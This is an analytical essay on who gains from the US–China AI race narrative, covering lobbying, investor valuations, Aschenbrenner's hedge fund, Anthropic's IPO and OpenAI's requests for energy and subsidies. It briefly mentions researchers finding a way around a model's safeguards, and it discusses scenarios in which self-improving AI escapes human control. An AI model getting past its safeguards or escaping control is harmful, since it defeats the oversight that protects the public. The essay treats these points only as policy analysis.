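# Who benefits from promoting the AI race narrative

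## The race narrative and the interests that attach to it

The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing for supremacy in artificial intelligence, that the outcome will be decisive, and that the speaker's own country must therefore win. American politicians of both parties repeat it. So do the heads of several large AI companies, often when asking for a subsidy, a contract or an exemption from a rule. A beneficiary of the narrative is anyone who gains when other people believe it, whether or not they promote it and whatever their motive.

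American alarm about Chinese AI dates from 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress, warned that the United States was not ready. In October 2022 the Biden administration's Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats these controls as a decisive shift because they directly targeted compute, the chips and data-center capacity that developers use to train and run AI models.

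In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that performed about as well as some of the leading American ones. Within days the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that Americans took as proof they were falling behind (Liu and Widder, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, 2026). That July the Trump White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Its first sentence, which the law professors Arbel and Tokson quote in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), says the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Liu and Widder were writing in November 2026, the week Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen to continue their talks on AI, when people were again asking which country was ahead.

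### Three claims in one

The narrative claims that the two countries compete, that the winner takes a decisive prize, and that a given policy helps one of them win. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. A person can accept that the countries compete without supporting a particular chip rule or tax break.

Few people on any side deny that the US and China are competing over AI. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* calls the competition real but questions whether the winner would gain a permanent advantage and whether maximum acceleration is the right policy. People mainly dispute what the two countries are competing for. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the race framework obscures two quite different strategies: American firms use private capital to build bigger and more sophisticated models, while Chinese state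 planning favors self-reliance in chips, and China leads in AI for the physical world. Yi-Ling Liu's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, points out that China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The countries may well be competing, then, without both pursuing AGI.

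*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the danger that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start once the race narrative takes hold. A mistaken claim that China is racing could then become true a few years later, partly because people made it.

The claim that the winner gains a decisive prize is the most ambitious of the three. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the reasoning behind it the dominance doctrine. It holds that once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, progress will no longer depend on how many talented researchers a country has, and improvements will compound. Whoever crosses that threshold first would see even a small lead widen and would turn it into weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation or missile defenses that undo nuclear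 deterrence. The leader could then neutralize its rivals with little effort and stop them from ever catching up. This assumes that the leader keeps control of its own systems, so people who expect humanity to lose control of them can accept the forecast of very fast progress and still conclude that nobody wins.

Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a prize for other reasons. They argue that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks. OpenAI disclosed little about how its first reasoning model, o1, worked when it released the model in September 2024. But the release showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. By this argument, a leader who speeds up may help its competitors speed up too. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips lasted for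 decades, because they rested on factories and unwritten know-how. They also allow that self-improving AI might produce a durable lead if its growth were exponential, but they doubt it would be, because they expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become bottlenecks.

The main question, then, is how long AI-driven AI research would keep compounding before it hit a physical limit. The ease with which ideas leak does not answer it, since a country can know exactly how a model works and still lack the chips to build one. If the compounding stops early, Arbel and Tokson are right that an American lead is worth having but no different in kind from a lead in any other competitive industry.

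People who agree on the prize in the AI race can still favor opposite policies. *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (Axios, 2025) covers a September 2025 event at which Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China amounted to "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, CEO of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the government should control the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology around the world. Both invoked the national interest, and each took the position that suited their own company, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and AMD sells chips.

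No one has settled what winning the AI race means. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* considers two readings. If winning means military supremacy, a government will want to guard its technology closely, even from third countries that might leak it. If it means economic supremacy, a wide market for American products looks like victory. The Biden administration leaned toward denying others access to the technology. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology.

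In the summer of 2026, the race narrative's call for national acceleration conflicted in US policy with the warning that AI is dangerous enough to require a collective slowdown, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). Many of the big players want to believe both the narrative and the warning.

### Why a company lobbies and a household does not

Suppose Congress is considering a $1 billion subsidy for one AI company, and the country's 130 million households will pay for it equally, at $7.69 each. A lobbying campaign that raises the odds of passage by ten percentage points is worth up to $100 million to the company. A campaign that lowers the odds by the same amount is worth 77 cents to a household, too little to justify the effort of finding out that the bill exists. The households together have as much at stake as the company, but each does best by letting the others pay for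 the opposing campaign. Economists call this a case of concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. The company lobbies and the households do not, whether or not the subsidy is a good use of public money.

Similarly, a safety rule may cost a handful of AI developers a great deal while spreading its protection thinly over everyone else. Where large companies are on both sides, as they are over chip sales to China, we can predict a fight from their stakes in the outcome, but not who will win.

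A company asking legislators for money needs a reason beyond its own benefit. Race framing, which presents a particular request as necessary to win the race, gives legislators a public reason to agree. It may also lead a household to think it is getting something for its $7.69. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, made a milder version of the point in a news report that ArcaMax carried. He called the competition real but said the narrative is "used to unlock" other policies that people should judge on their merits, such as federal preemption (a federal law overriding state AI laws) and faster infrastructure building.

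Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gave a name to the alliance between a public cause and a private gain. Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly ones, and that some feared he would succeed in getting rid of them. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for such laws on principle, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to close one day a week. Yandle thought such efforts succeed most often when a broad public concern has a "solution" that happens to move resources to a particular group.

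In Yandle's terms, the Baptists in the AI case are people who sincerely fear that the Chinese Communist Party will control the most powerful AI, and the bootleggers are firms that would profit if Washington acted on that fear. The analogy is imperfect because Yandle's bootleggers want a rule, while many of those who invoke China want one removed. His two groups are also different people, whereas the same AI executive may both have this fear and own shares in a firm that would profit.

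Any side in the debate can accuse another of being bootleggers. In a 2023 essay for his firm a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen suggested that people who receive a salary or a grant for raising alarm about AI probably are. The same essay names Chinese global dominance as the greatest risk of AI, and a16z later paid for a website that warned Californians that a state AI safety bill would let China take the lead. By his own test, Andreessen's motives are also open to question. But he also wrote that identifying the actors and impugning their motives is not enough, and that one has to consider the arguments on their merits, which applies equally to his own.

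### Threat inflation and securitization

Critics often accuse the narrative's promoters of threat inflation, or describing a danger as greater than the evidence supports. The usual American precedents are the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap" of the Cold War, neither of which existed. Officials made policy based on estimates that overstated Soviet strength.

Securitization means presenting an issue as a matter of national survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a clear example when he ordered AI into a variety of military systems. He stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson). Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend. A speaker can securitize an issue without inflating the threat, since some threats are grave. To show inflation,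 a critic has to compare the claim with the evidence.

In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks review the academic literature, covering 62 publications from 2024 or earlier, along with major policy documents. Writers who accept the idea of an AI cold war give reasons unrelated to profit for treating AI as a security issue: most AI has both civilian and military uses, software is harder to contain within borders than missiles are, and states are already investing heavily in military AI. Critics reply that the narrative exaggerates China's capabilities and benefits technology firms and defense contractors through fewer rules and more public money. They add that it feeds militarization on both sides and damages joint research and regulation. Some of the critics who write about corporate interests nevertheless think the rhetoric rests partly on genuine belief.

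The charge of exaggeration has held up less well than the rest. It relies partly on a 2024 count of 61 notable machine-learning models from the United States and 15 from China, which predates R1 and shows little about how far the best Chinese model trails the best American one. The review is also an interpretation of the literature and doesn't tally opinions. Searching for the phrase "AI cold war" finds people who chose to use or attack it, so the results are a poor guide to what experts in general believe.

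### Benefit, motive and truth

Much of the debate merges three questions: who benefits from the narrative, why they repeat it, and whether it is true. An episode from 2017, which the New Yorker reported and Transformer retells, shows why they should be separated. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers that China had already begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. OpenAI stood to benefit from that funding. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", which is an opinion about Altman's motive. Neither the size of OpenAI's request nor the official's opinion establishes whether China had such a project.

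Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Yi-Ling Liu and Coleman Snell address all three questions in a 2026 paper, whose argument Liu set out in a Transformer article that May. They mainly argue that the US technology industry has promoted the race narrative to advance a policy agenda that includes export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. They draw on the industry's public statements, chiefly newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional testimony. For instance, the day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the AI company Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan. OpenAI's submission to the government on the Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal.

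Some advocates of the race narrative, Liu writes, are "true believers with legitimate concerns", while others want contracts, looser rules or investment returns. She argues that, whatever their motives, the narrative may misrepresent what China is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a stronger claim from Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His conclusion covers only the version of the narrative in which the winner gains a decisive prize, and doesn't address ordinary competition between the two countries.

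Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, reports that industry witnesses often invoked rivalry between nations and that some senators then took up the link between unfettered AI development and American values. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces the national-security frame through the Action Plan submissions of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, follows race rhetoric through fights over antitrust, data privacy and industrial policy, and says it grew from an occasional talking point into an institutionalized position.

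Speakers in this material describe China differently depending on what they are asking for. In the Senate hearings, the head of one AI company cautioned against copying regulations that China had put in place. In the privacy debates that AI Now describes, lobbyists portrayed China as a place where companies use personal data without restraint, although China has a growing body of data-protection law. China's regulations and its supposed lack of them have thus both been used to argue against regulation. This gives reason to suspect that some speakers settled on their conclusion first, though it does not show which of them believed what they were saying.

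The Transformer article suggests that the narrative's promoters also include people outside industry. Liu traces the 2022 chip controls partly to officials and researchers who worried about catastrophic risks from AI. She names two research organizations, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Both received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The article discloses that the same foundation is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits.

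## How race claims help firms and funds raise private capital

A government that thinks it must not lose the AI race has a reason to keep buying from its AI companies and to shield them from foreign rivals. It might even rescue them if they ran out of money. Investors who expect this will see less risk in an AI company and pay more for its shares.

Suppose an investor gives a start-up a 50% chance of being worth $200 billion in five years and a 50% chance of being worth nothing. The expected value is $100 billion. If she wants a return of 15% a year for taking the risk, the company is worth about $50 billion to her today. Then someone persuades her that Washington cannot let the company lose. She now expects government contracts to raise the chance of success to 60%, and assumes that a rescue would leave shareholders with $25 billion if the company fails. The expected value rises to $130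 billion. Because the investment looks safer, she accepts a return of 12% a year, which makes the company worth about $74 billion to her today. Her valuation has risen by almost half without any improvement in the company's technology.

The prospect of a government rescue is the weakest part of this argument. A government that needs a company's engineers and data centers can keep them working without saving the shareholders. When the U.S. government rescued General Motors in 2009, the old shareholders got nothing. The prospect of a rescue should therefore matter more to AI companies' lenders than to their shareholders.

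The race narrative can also raise the price of AI shares by persuading investors that AI is a decisive technology. An investor who believes this will pay more for the shares even if she expects nothing from the government. A high share price therefore doesn't show whether investors expect government support or believe in the technology itself.

### Aschenbrenner's essay and his fund

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher recently fired by OpenAI, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead". It forecast that AI models would match human intelligence in 2027 and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would follow by 2030 (Cassidy, 2026, *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?*). Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI and wrote that "the free world's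 very survival is at stake". According to Transformer, he called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and energy to beat China. He also predicted that "national security forces not seen in half a century will be unleashed" (quoted in The Free Press).

Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checks two of Aschenbrenner's views on where to build AI data centers against later events. Aschenbrenner argued that only America's abundant natural gas could power a trillion-dollar cluster of chips. Companies either followed him or reached the same conclusion themselves, and Meta has since ordered ten gas plants for a single data-center project. He also asked, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?", expecting the answer to be no. Despite the supposed stakes for national survival, developers are building a site there called Stargate UAE, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts.

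The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Fortune (2025) that he could imagine "some general or national security person" reading the essay and demanding action. Investors backed Aschenbrenner when he started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, later that year. The seed money came from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and from the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026).

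Competition with China probably explains less of Aschenbrenner's investment success than Transformer suggests when it says the race narrative turned out to be "a lucrative investment thesis" for him. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the New Yorker's description of what financiers call the "Leopold trade," which involves buying shares in data-center suppliers and betting against software companies that AI might displace. The trade pays off if companies spend heavily on AI and the software companies suffer, whichever country is ahead. Some of the best-known investments by Aschenbrenner's fund are in companies outside the United States. It made a fortune on SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, and also bought shares in Kioxia, a Japanese one.

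The fund's regulatory filings also suggest that it was not simply buying whatever America needs to beat China. Large investment managers in the United States must report certain holdings every quarter. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) lists the positions reported for the first quarter of 2026, which total $13.68 billion. Of this, $8.46 billion is the notional value of put options on "essentially every major AI chip name". Aschenbrenner had called for a national build-out of chips, but these options would gain value if chip shares fell. The puts may have been insurance for his other holdings, and their notional value is much larger than what he paid for them. Such reports also leave out foreign-listed shares, private stakes and short sales.

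The fund's returns were extraordinary until July 2026. Varun gives them as 67%, 33% and 56% in the last three quarters of 2025, and 439% in the first half of 2026. The fund had borrowed heavily, and when memory-chip shares dropped by about 30%, its banks demanded more collateral. Roytburg reports that Aschenbrenner sold most of his publicly traded holdings to Citadel, a larger hedge fund, at more than 10% below market value. The fund had peaked at $45 billion and was left with about $10 billion. The US government did not rescue him, and chip shares had their worst month since 2002 despite the race narrative.

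Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives the latest reported returns, a 65% loss for the third quarter and an 88.5% gain for the year through September. At those rates, $100 invested in January grew to about $539 by the end of June, then fell to about $189 by the end of September.

Later investors did much worse. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a Tencent News account of Aschenbrenner's November letter to investors, reports that the fund started with just over $100 million. It had more than $4 billion in early 2026 and nearly $40 billion at the end of June. A 439% return turns $4 billion into about $22 billion. Unless the June figure includes borrowed money, much of the rest was probably new money, and investors who put money in just before July lost about two-thirds of it.

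At the end of September, the fund held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian AI cloud company, and smaller stakes in data-center and bitcoin-mining firms, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, though the fund may have sold before then. The fund's most valuable private holding was Anthropic, in which it first invested in early 2025 at a valuation of about $60 billion. That investment had risen about 14.8-fold at the price of Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026, according to 晓静. After the offering, about 70% of the portfolio was in publicly traded shares.

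The November letter predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. In 晓静's summary, it justifies the fund's investments by arguing that AI has begun to speed up AI research while memory, power and compute remain scarce. An investor could accept this argument about technology and supply without any view on China. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence' in 2028* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund is not taking new money for now. The letter is therefore less of a sales document than the essay may have been.

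The China argument may have mattered most at the start. It gave investors a reason to expect the build-out to continue even if profits came slowly, because the government would insist on it. But the essay that made this argument also made forecasts about AI spending and capabilities that came true, and those forecasts alone could have attracted the money.

### Patriotic funds and geopolitical advice

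Some venture capitalists appeal to the national interest in a fund's name. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has a practice called American Dynamism, which invests in companies that it says support the national interest, in fields such as aerospace, defense, manufacturing and public safety. It offers pension funds and wealthy families a share of future profits and a patriotic reason to invest. Fear of China can also increase those profits, since many of these companies hope to sell to the government, which buys more when it fears China.

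National purpose is a modest part of a16z's own fundraising, however. Its American Dynamism funds received $600 million of the $7.2 billion the firm raised in April 2024 and about $1.2 billion of the roughly $15 billion it announced in January 2026, or around 8% each time. Most of the firm's money for AI came through funds with ordinary commercial labels, although its partners use race framing to promote the whole firm's political aims.

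Banks can sell advice about the competition without taking a side in it. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report for clients, calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race" and says that the success of AI companies "will increasingly track their country's fortunes". If that were right, investors would have good reason to consider national policy when they value a company, as the worked example above assumes. But the bank rates the two countries qualitatively and doesn't estimate how much of a company's value comes from its nationality.

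A bank that advises on geopolitics gains if its clients think geopolitics matters to their business, whether or not they think America will win. The report is less flattering to American AI than a fundraising pitch would be. It describes the American lead as narrower and more fragile than most people suppose. It also warns that the productivity gains that would justify the investment have not yet appeared in the wider economy, and that worries about a bubble persist.

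### What companies say when they can be sued

In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, speaking for Anthropic, told the Senate that "the country that leads in AI will shape the 21st-century global order" (Chhabra (2025)). Six months later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for an IPO. The main part of a registration statement is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to potential investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue a company over a materially false statement in its prospectus without having to prove intent to deceive.

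A prospectus is therefore a better guide than a speech, but only for claims specific enough to be proved false. Chhabra's sentence is too general for that, so it would carry little legal risk in either place. A company would take a real legal risk if it told investors to expect a certain sum from government contracts, or a government guarantee of its debts, when it had no such promise. Those are the claims that would justify paying more for a company because of the race.

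A mention of China among the risks shows much less. Lawyers list almost everything that could go wrong, because investors who were warned have a weaker case if they sue later. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* made fun of the habit in a mock prospectus for an AI company. The first risk factor warns that the company's products might cause the collapse of civilization, and ends with "Also, China." Figures are better evidence of what a company expects, such as the revenue it thinks Chinese rivals could take or the share of its sales that depends on the government.

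In June 2026, within two weeks of Anthropic's draft filing, the US government gave prospective shareholders a more concrete worry by barring foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, Mythos and Fable. Semafor observed that it is hard to take a company public at close to $1 trillion when one of its key products is off the market. Fortune (2026) pointed out that foreign customers might turn to Chinese models. The Pentagon, which had already clashed with Anthropic over military uses of its Claude models, said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work elsewhere.

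Critics said Anthropic's own warnings helped bring on the ban. *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (Ars Technica, 2026) includes a Financial Times count of words published that year by AI companies and their chiefs. About five in every thousand of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. The count cannot show that the warnings caused the ban, and Fortune cites reports that it was triggered more directly when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards and told the White House. But the episode shows that national importance doesn't always protect a company, because a government that considers a technology vital to national survival may decide to control it at the shareholders' expense.

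That same month, Anthropic was asking Washington for help against the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accused of copying its models' abilities on a large scale. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, wrote that the dispute raised the question of how well any American AI company could defend its lead. China was therefore a reason both for the government to help Anthropic and for investors to doubt its future profits. Investors still bought the shares in November, after a summer in which Washington had often opposed the company. It seems unlikely that they were paying mainly for political protection.

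### When Chinese progress lowers share prices

Race talk alone was not enough to lift AI shares in the days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Trump called the model a "wake-up call", and Schumer said it was a reason for Congress to invest in AI. But Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its value, or nearly $600 billion, in one day, according to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China*. Other AI shares also fell.

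R1 showed investors that a Chinese company had nearly caught up, which strengthened the case for public support. The company also said it had done so cheaply, which suggested that developers might need fewer of Nvidia's chips. That claim threatened American AI developers too. Cassidy notes that the optimistic case for AI shares depends on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic dominating the industry and on customers paying high prices for their models. A rival that gives away a similar model undermines both assumptions.

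The fall shows that any effect race talk had on Nvidia's share price that day was too small to outweigh bad news about demand, although the shares might have fallen further without it. It also suggests that a Chinese threat is useful to a company raising money when the rival is distant or state-directed, since such a rival can justify more spending. A cheap rival that customers can try for themselves makes the spending look wasteful.

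The Diplomat argues that tech executives have a clear financial interest in the race, and that their rhetoric "seems to be working". Its main example is Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. But the companies behind Stargate also expected to sell what they built. The White House announced the plan the day after DeepSeek released R1, too soon for alarm about DeepSeek to have led to it, though earlier race talk may have helped. The Diplomat's article and Transformer's coverage of Aschenbrenner's fund both show that the talk and the money arrived at about the same time, but neither tries to estimate how much money would have come without the talk.

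To separate the effect of race claims from general enthusiasm for AI, a researcher could look at share prices on days when officials made strong statements about the race but there was no news about AI models, spending or chip rules. General enthusiasm should lift a South Korean memory-chip maker as well as an American one, while the promise of Washington's protection should mainly help the American one. If American companies consistently gained more than similar foreign ones on those days, that would be good evidence that investors value the race itself. The cases of Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and DeepSeek don't provide that evidence. On the whole, they suggest that investors care more about how fast AI improves and who will pay for it.

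## Requests for public money and energy

AI companies also ask the government for help directly. On October 27, 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane, sent a letter to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane (2025) wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51 GW. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. He called the difference an "electron gap" and asked the government to close it by aiming for 100 GW of new capacity a year, almost twice the US figure for 2024.

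### What OpenAI asked for

Lehane proposed several ways to reach that target, and they would help different companies.

| Request | Does it cover data centers? | Argument about China | Who would collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the 35% chip-factory tax credit | Yes, along with AI servers, grid equipment and chip suppliers | None of its own | Owners of data centers, makers of servers and transformers |
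| Grants, cost-sharing, loans and loan guarantees | No, only manufacturers | China distorts the markets for metals and chip materials | Metal producers, makers of transformers and cables |
| A reserve of copper, aluminum, rare earths and raw chip materials | No | The US depends on China for supplies | Mining and metal companies |
| Federal loans and grants for transmission lines | Only by connecting them | None of its own | Utilities and construction companies |
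| Faster permits and grid connections | Yes | The US cannot keep its AI lead if the electron gap persists | Developers of data centers and power plants |
| 100 GW of new capacity a year | It covers power for all users | The electron gap | Energy companies, and AI companies as large customers |

Of these, only the tax credit would put federal money directly into commercial data centers. Congress created it in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 for plants that make chips or chipmaking equipment. It is probably the most valuable request on the list for OpenAI, yet Lehane made no specific argument about China for it, writing only that it would lower the cost of capital and attract private money. He invoked the race in the letter's opening pages, which are about electricity. The tax credit wouldn't generate any electricity, and by making data centers cheaper to build, it would increase demand for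 power and could worsen the shortage.

Lehane also wrote that OpenAI's Stargate project would soon secure its full commitment of $500 billion and 10 GW. If all $500 billion qualified, a 35% credit would be worth $175 billion. The real figure would be lower, because land doesn't qualify and some of the spending would come before any change in the law. OpenAI was renting its computing from companies such as Oracle and Microsoft. Those companies or their landlords would claim the credit, and OpenAI would gain only if they passed it on in lower prices. SiliconANGLE (2025) still counted OpenAI among the largest potential beneficiaries.

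The China argument fits the requests for manufacturers better. A company may reasonably hesitate to build an American smelter if a subsidized Chinese competitor can undercut it, and a loan guarantee or a government stockpile would reduce that risk. OpenAI would gain more slowly, through shorter waits for transformers. It might lose at first, because buying copper for a government reserve raises the price for everyone else.

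Faster permits cost the Treasury little but may disadvantage other people. Lehane wanted simple AI infrastructure projects to "skip the line" for grid connections, which would leave other projects waiting longer. He also suggested that agencies consider national security to speed up environmental reviews of AI projects on federal land, a mild form of securitization. In the same letter, he proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would build secure data centers for defense and intelligence agencies.

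### The electron gap

Capacity is what a power plant can produce at full output. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so the electricity that a country gets also depends on the capacity factor, which is the share of the maximum that its plants actually produce over a year. Most of what China added in 2024 was solar and wind. Suppose the new Chinese plants average 22% and the new American ones 25%, since American solar farms tend to get more sun. These are round assumptions rather than measurements. A year has 8,760 hours, so the new plants would produce the following in terawatt-hours (TWh):

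- China: 429 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.22 ≈ 827 TWh a year
- United States: 51 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.25 ≈ 112 TWh a year

China's advantage is 8.4 to 1 in capacity and 7.4 to 1 in output. It would still be about 5 to 1 if the capacity factors were 18% and 30%.

The target is also much larger than anything OpenAI had pledged to build. The Stargate pledge was for 10 GW of data centers, which would use about 88 TWh a year if they ran constantly at full power. By this estimate, the plants that the United States added in 2024 would produce enough for all of them, if nobody else wanted the power and the grid could deliver it at the right hours. At a 25% capacity factor, 100 GW of new plants would produce 219 TWh a year, two and a half times what Stargate would use, and gas plants running at 60% could produce six times as much as Stargate would use. The target would add another 100 GW every year. Lehane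 wrote that it also covers ordinary demand and the replacement of old plants, so AI would need only part of it.

The gap shows that China can build power plants quickly and that electricity is unlikely to hold back its AI companies. It doesn't show how much of the new power goes to AI rather than to factories, air conditioners and electric cars. It also doesn't measure China's supply of chips, and with American export controls in place, China could have far more electricity than the United States and still have less compute.

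A more useful comparison would be how long a developer that already has chips must wait for power in each country. Lehane had good evidence of American delays. One transmission line in the Midwest took 13 years to complete, and critical equipment often takes more than two years to arrive. But he gave no waiting times for China, and these delays would hurt American developers even if China had no AI industry.

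Money may not fix all of the delays either. An analysis that OpenAI commissioned found that the company's building plans would need about 20% of the country's existing skilled tradespeople, such as specialized electricians and mechanics. Latitude Media's *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid* describes labor as another area where China has a large head start. If a shortage of these workers is causing the delays, more subsidies will mostly raise their wages until new workers finish training.

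The United States has followed China's energy example only in part. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Benefits for Data Centers* (June 2025) described how data-center owners could use federal tax credits for clean electricity. The tax law that Trump signed the next month phases out those credits for new solar and wind farms, although solar and wind account for most of China's power growth. Lehane did not ask Congress to restore the credits.

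### The dispute over a federal "backstop"

On November 5, 2025, nine days after Lehane sent his letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told an interviewer that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance chips for data centers. Under such a backstop, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly". Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, later quoted the exchange in a letter to OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman (Warren, 2026).

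Friar soon withdrew the remark. Altman wrote the next day that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", and that if OpenAI failed, other companies would carry on, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout. *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout* (Bajwa, 2025) adds that Altman acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for chip factories.

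Altman's denial is consistent with Lehane's letter, in which he asks for guarantees only for manufacturers, but it contradicts what Friar said. It also leaves out the tax credit, which could cost taxpayers more than a guarantee. If the government guarantees a $10 billion loan with a 10% chance of default, and half of the money is recoverable, the expected cost is 10% of $5 billion, or $500 million. A 35% tax credit on a $10 billion data center costs $3.5 billion whether the company succeeds or fails. The public was angry about the guarantee, which is the cheaper subsidy on these numbers, though it is more dangerous in a crash, when many AI companies might default together.

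Warren overstated her case at first. In a November 18 letter to Sacks and Kratsios, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, she wrote that OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could support its commercial data centers, but Lehane had mentioned that law in connection with manufacturers and raw materials. Warren was more careful in her January letter to Altman, where she pointed out that he had refused guarantees for OpenAI but not for the AI industry as a whole, and that OpenAI would benefit from help to the industry. She added that Sacks had not replied.

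Warren wrote that leadership in AI was critical to the economy and national security, but she objected to taxpayers bearing the losses while shareholders kept the profits. Altman suggested that governments could instead build and own AI infrastructure and keep the gains, perhaps as a "strategic national reserve of computing power". The public would then own something in return for its money, but whoever built the infrastructure would still have to buy chips, and OpenAI might hope to supply the models. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* also accepts industrial policy in principle, but argues that the government should backstop AI only on terms that serve the public.

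### Energy companies make the same argument

In its March 2025 submission for the AI Action Plan, Anthropic also asked for 50 GW of new power by 2027, all of it for the AI industry. OpenAI wanted twice that amount each year, but not all of it for AI.

Energy companies can profit from these targets whichever AI company or country wins. Regulated utilities generally earn a return on the lines and plants they build, so a forecast of rapid growth gives them a reason to build more. American Electric Power, whose Ohio subsidiary is building lines for a very large data-center project, praised its partnership with the government for making "billions of dollars" of transmission possible without higher rates. NextEra Energy and the investment company Brookfield have plans for a former uranium plant in Kentucky. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes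 these plans as part of a wider push by the administration to bring gas-powered data centers to old nuclear sites.

The nuclear industry particularly needs public support because reactors take many years to build and often go over budget. The reactor maker Westinghouse filed for an initial public offering in July 2026. Camacho (2026), in *US nuclear giant Westinghouse files for IPO*, reports that the company's partnership with the Trump administration includes federal help with large reactors and an equity stake for the government. Japan and the United States have considered energy projects under their 2025 trade deal that include up to $100 billion for Westinghouse reactors and up to $7 billion for the gas-pipeline company Kinder Morgan, according to Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*. They have also considered a gas and nuclear power plan worth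 up to $25 billion, which its developers present as an AI initiative.

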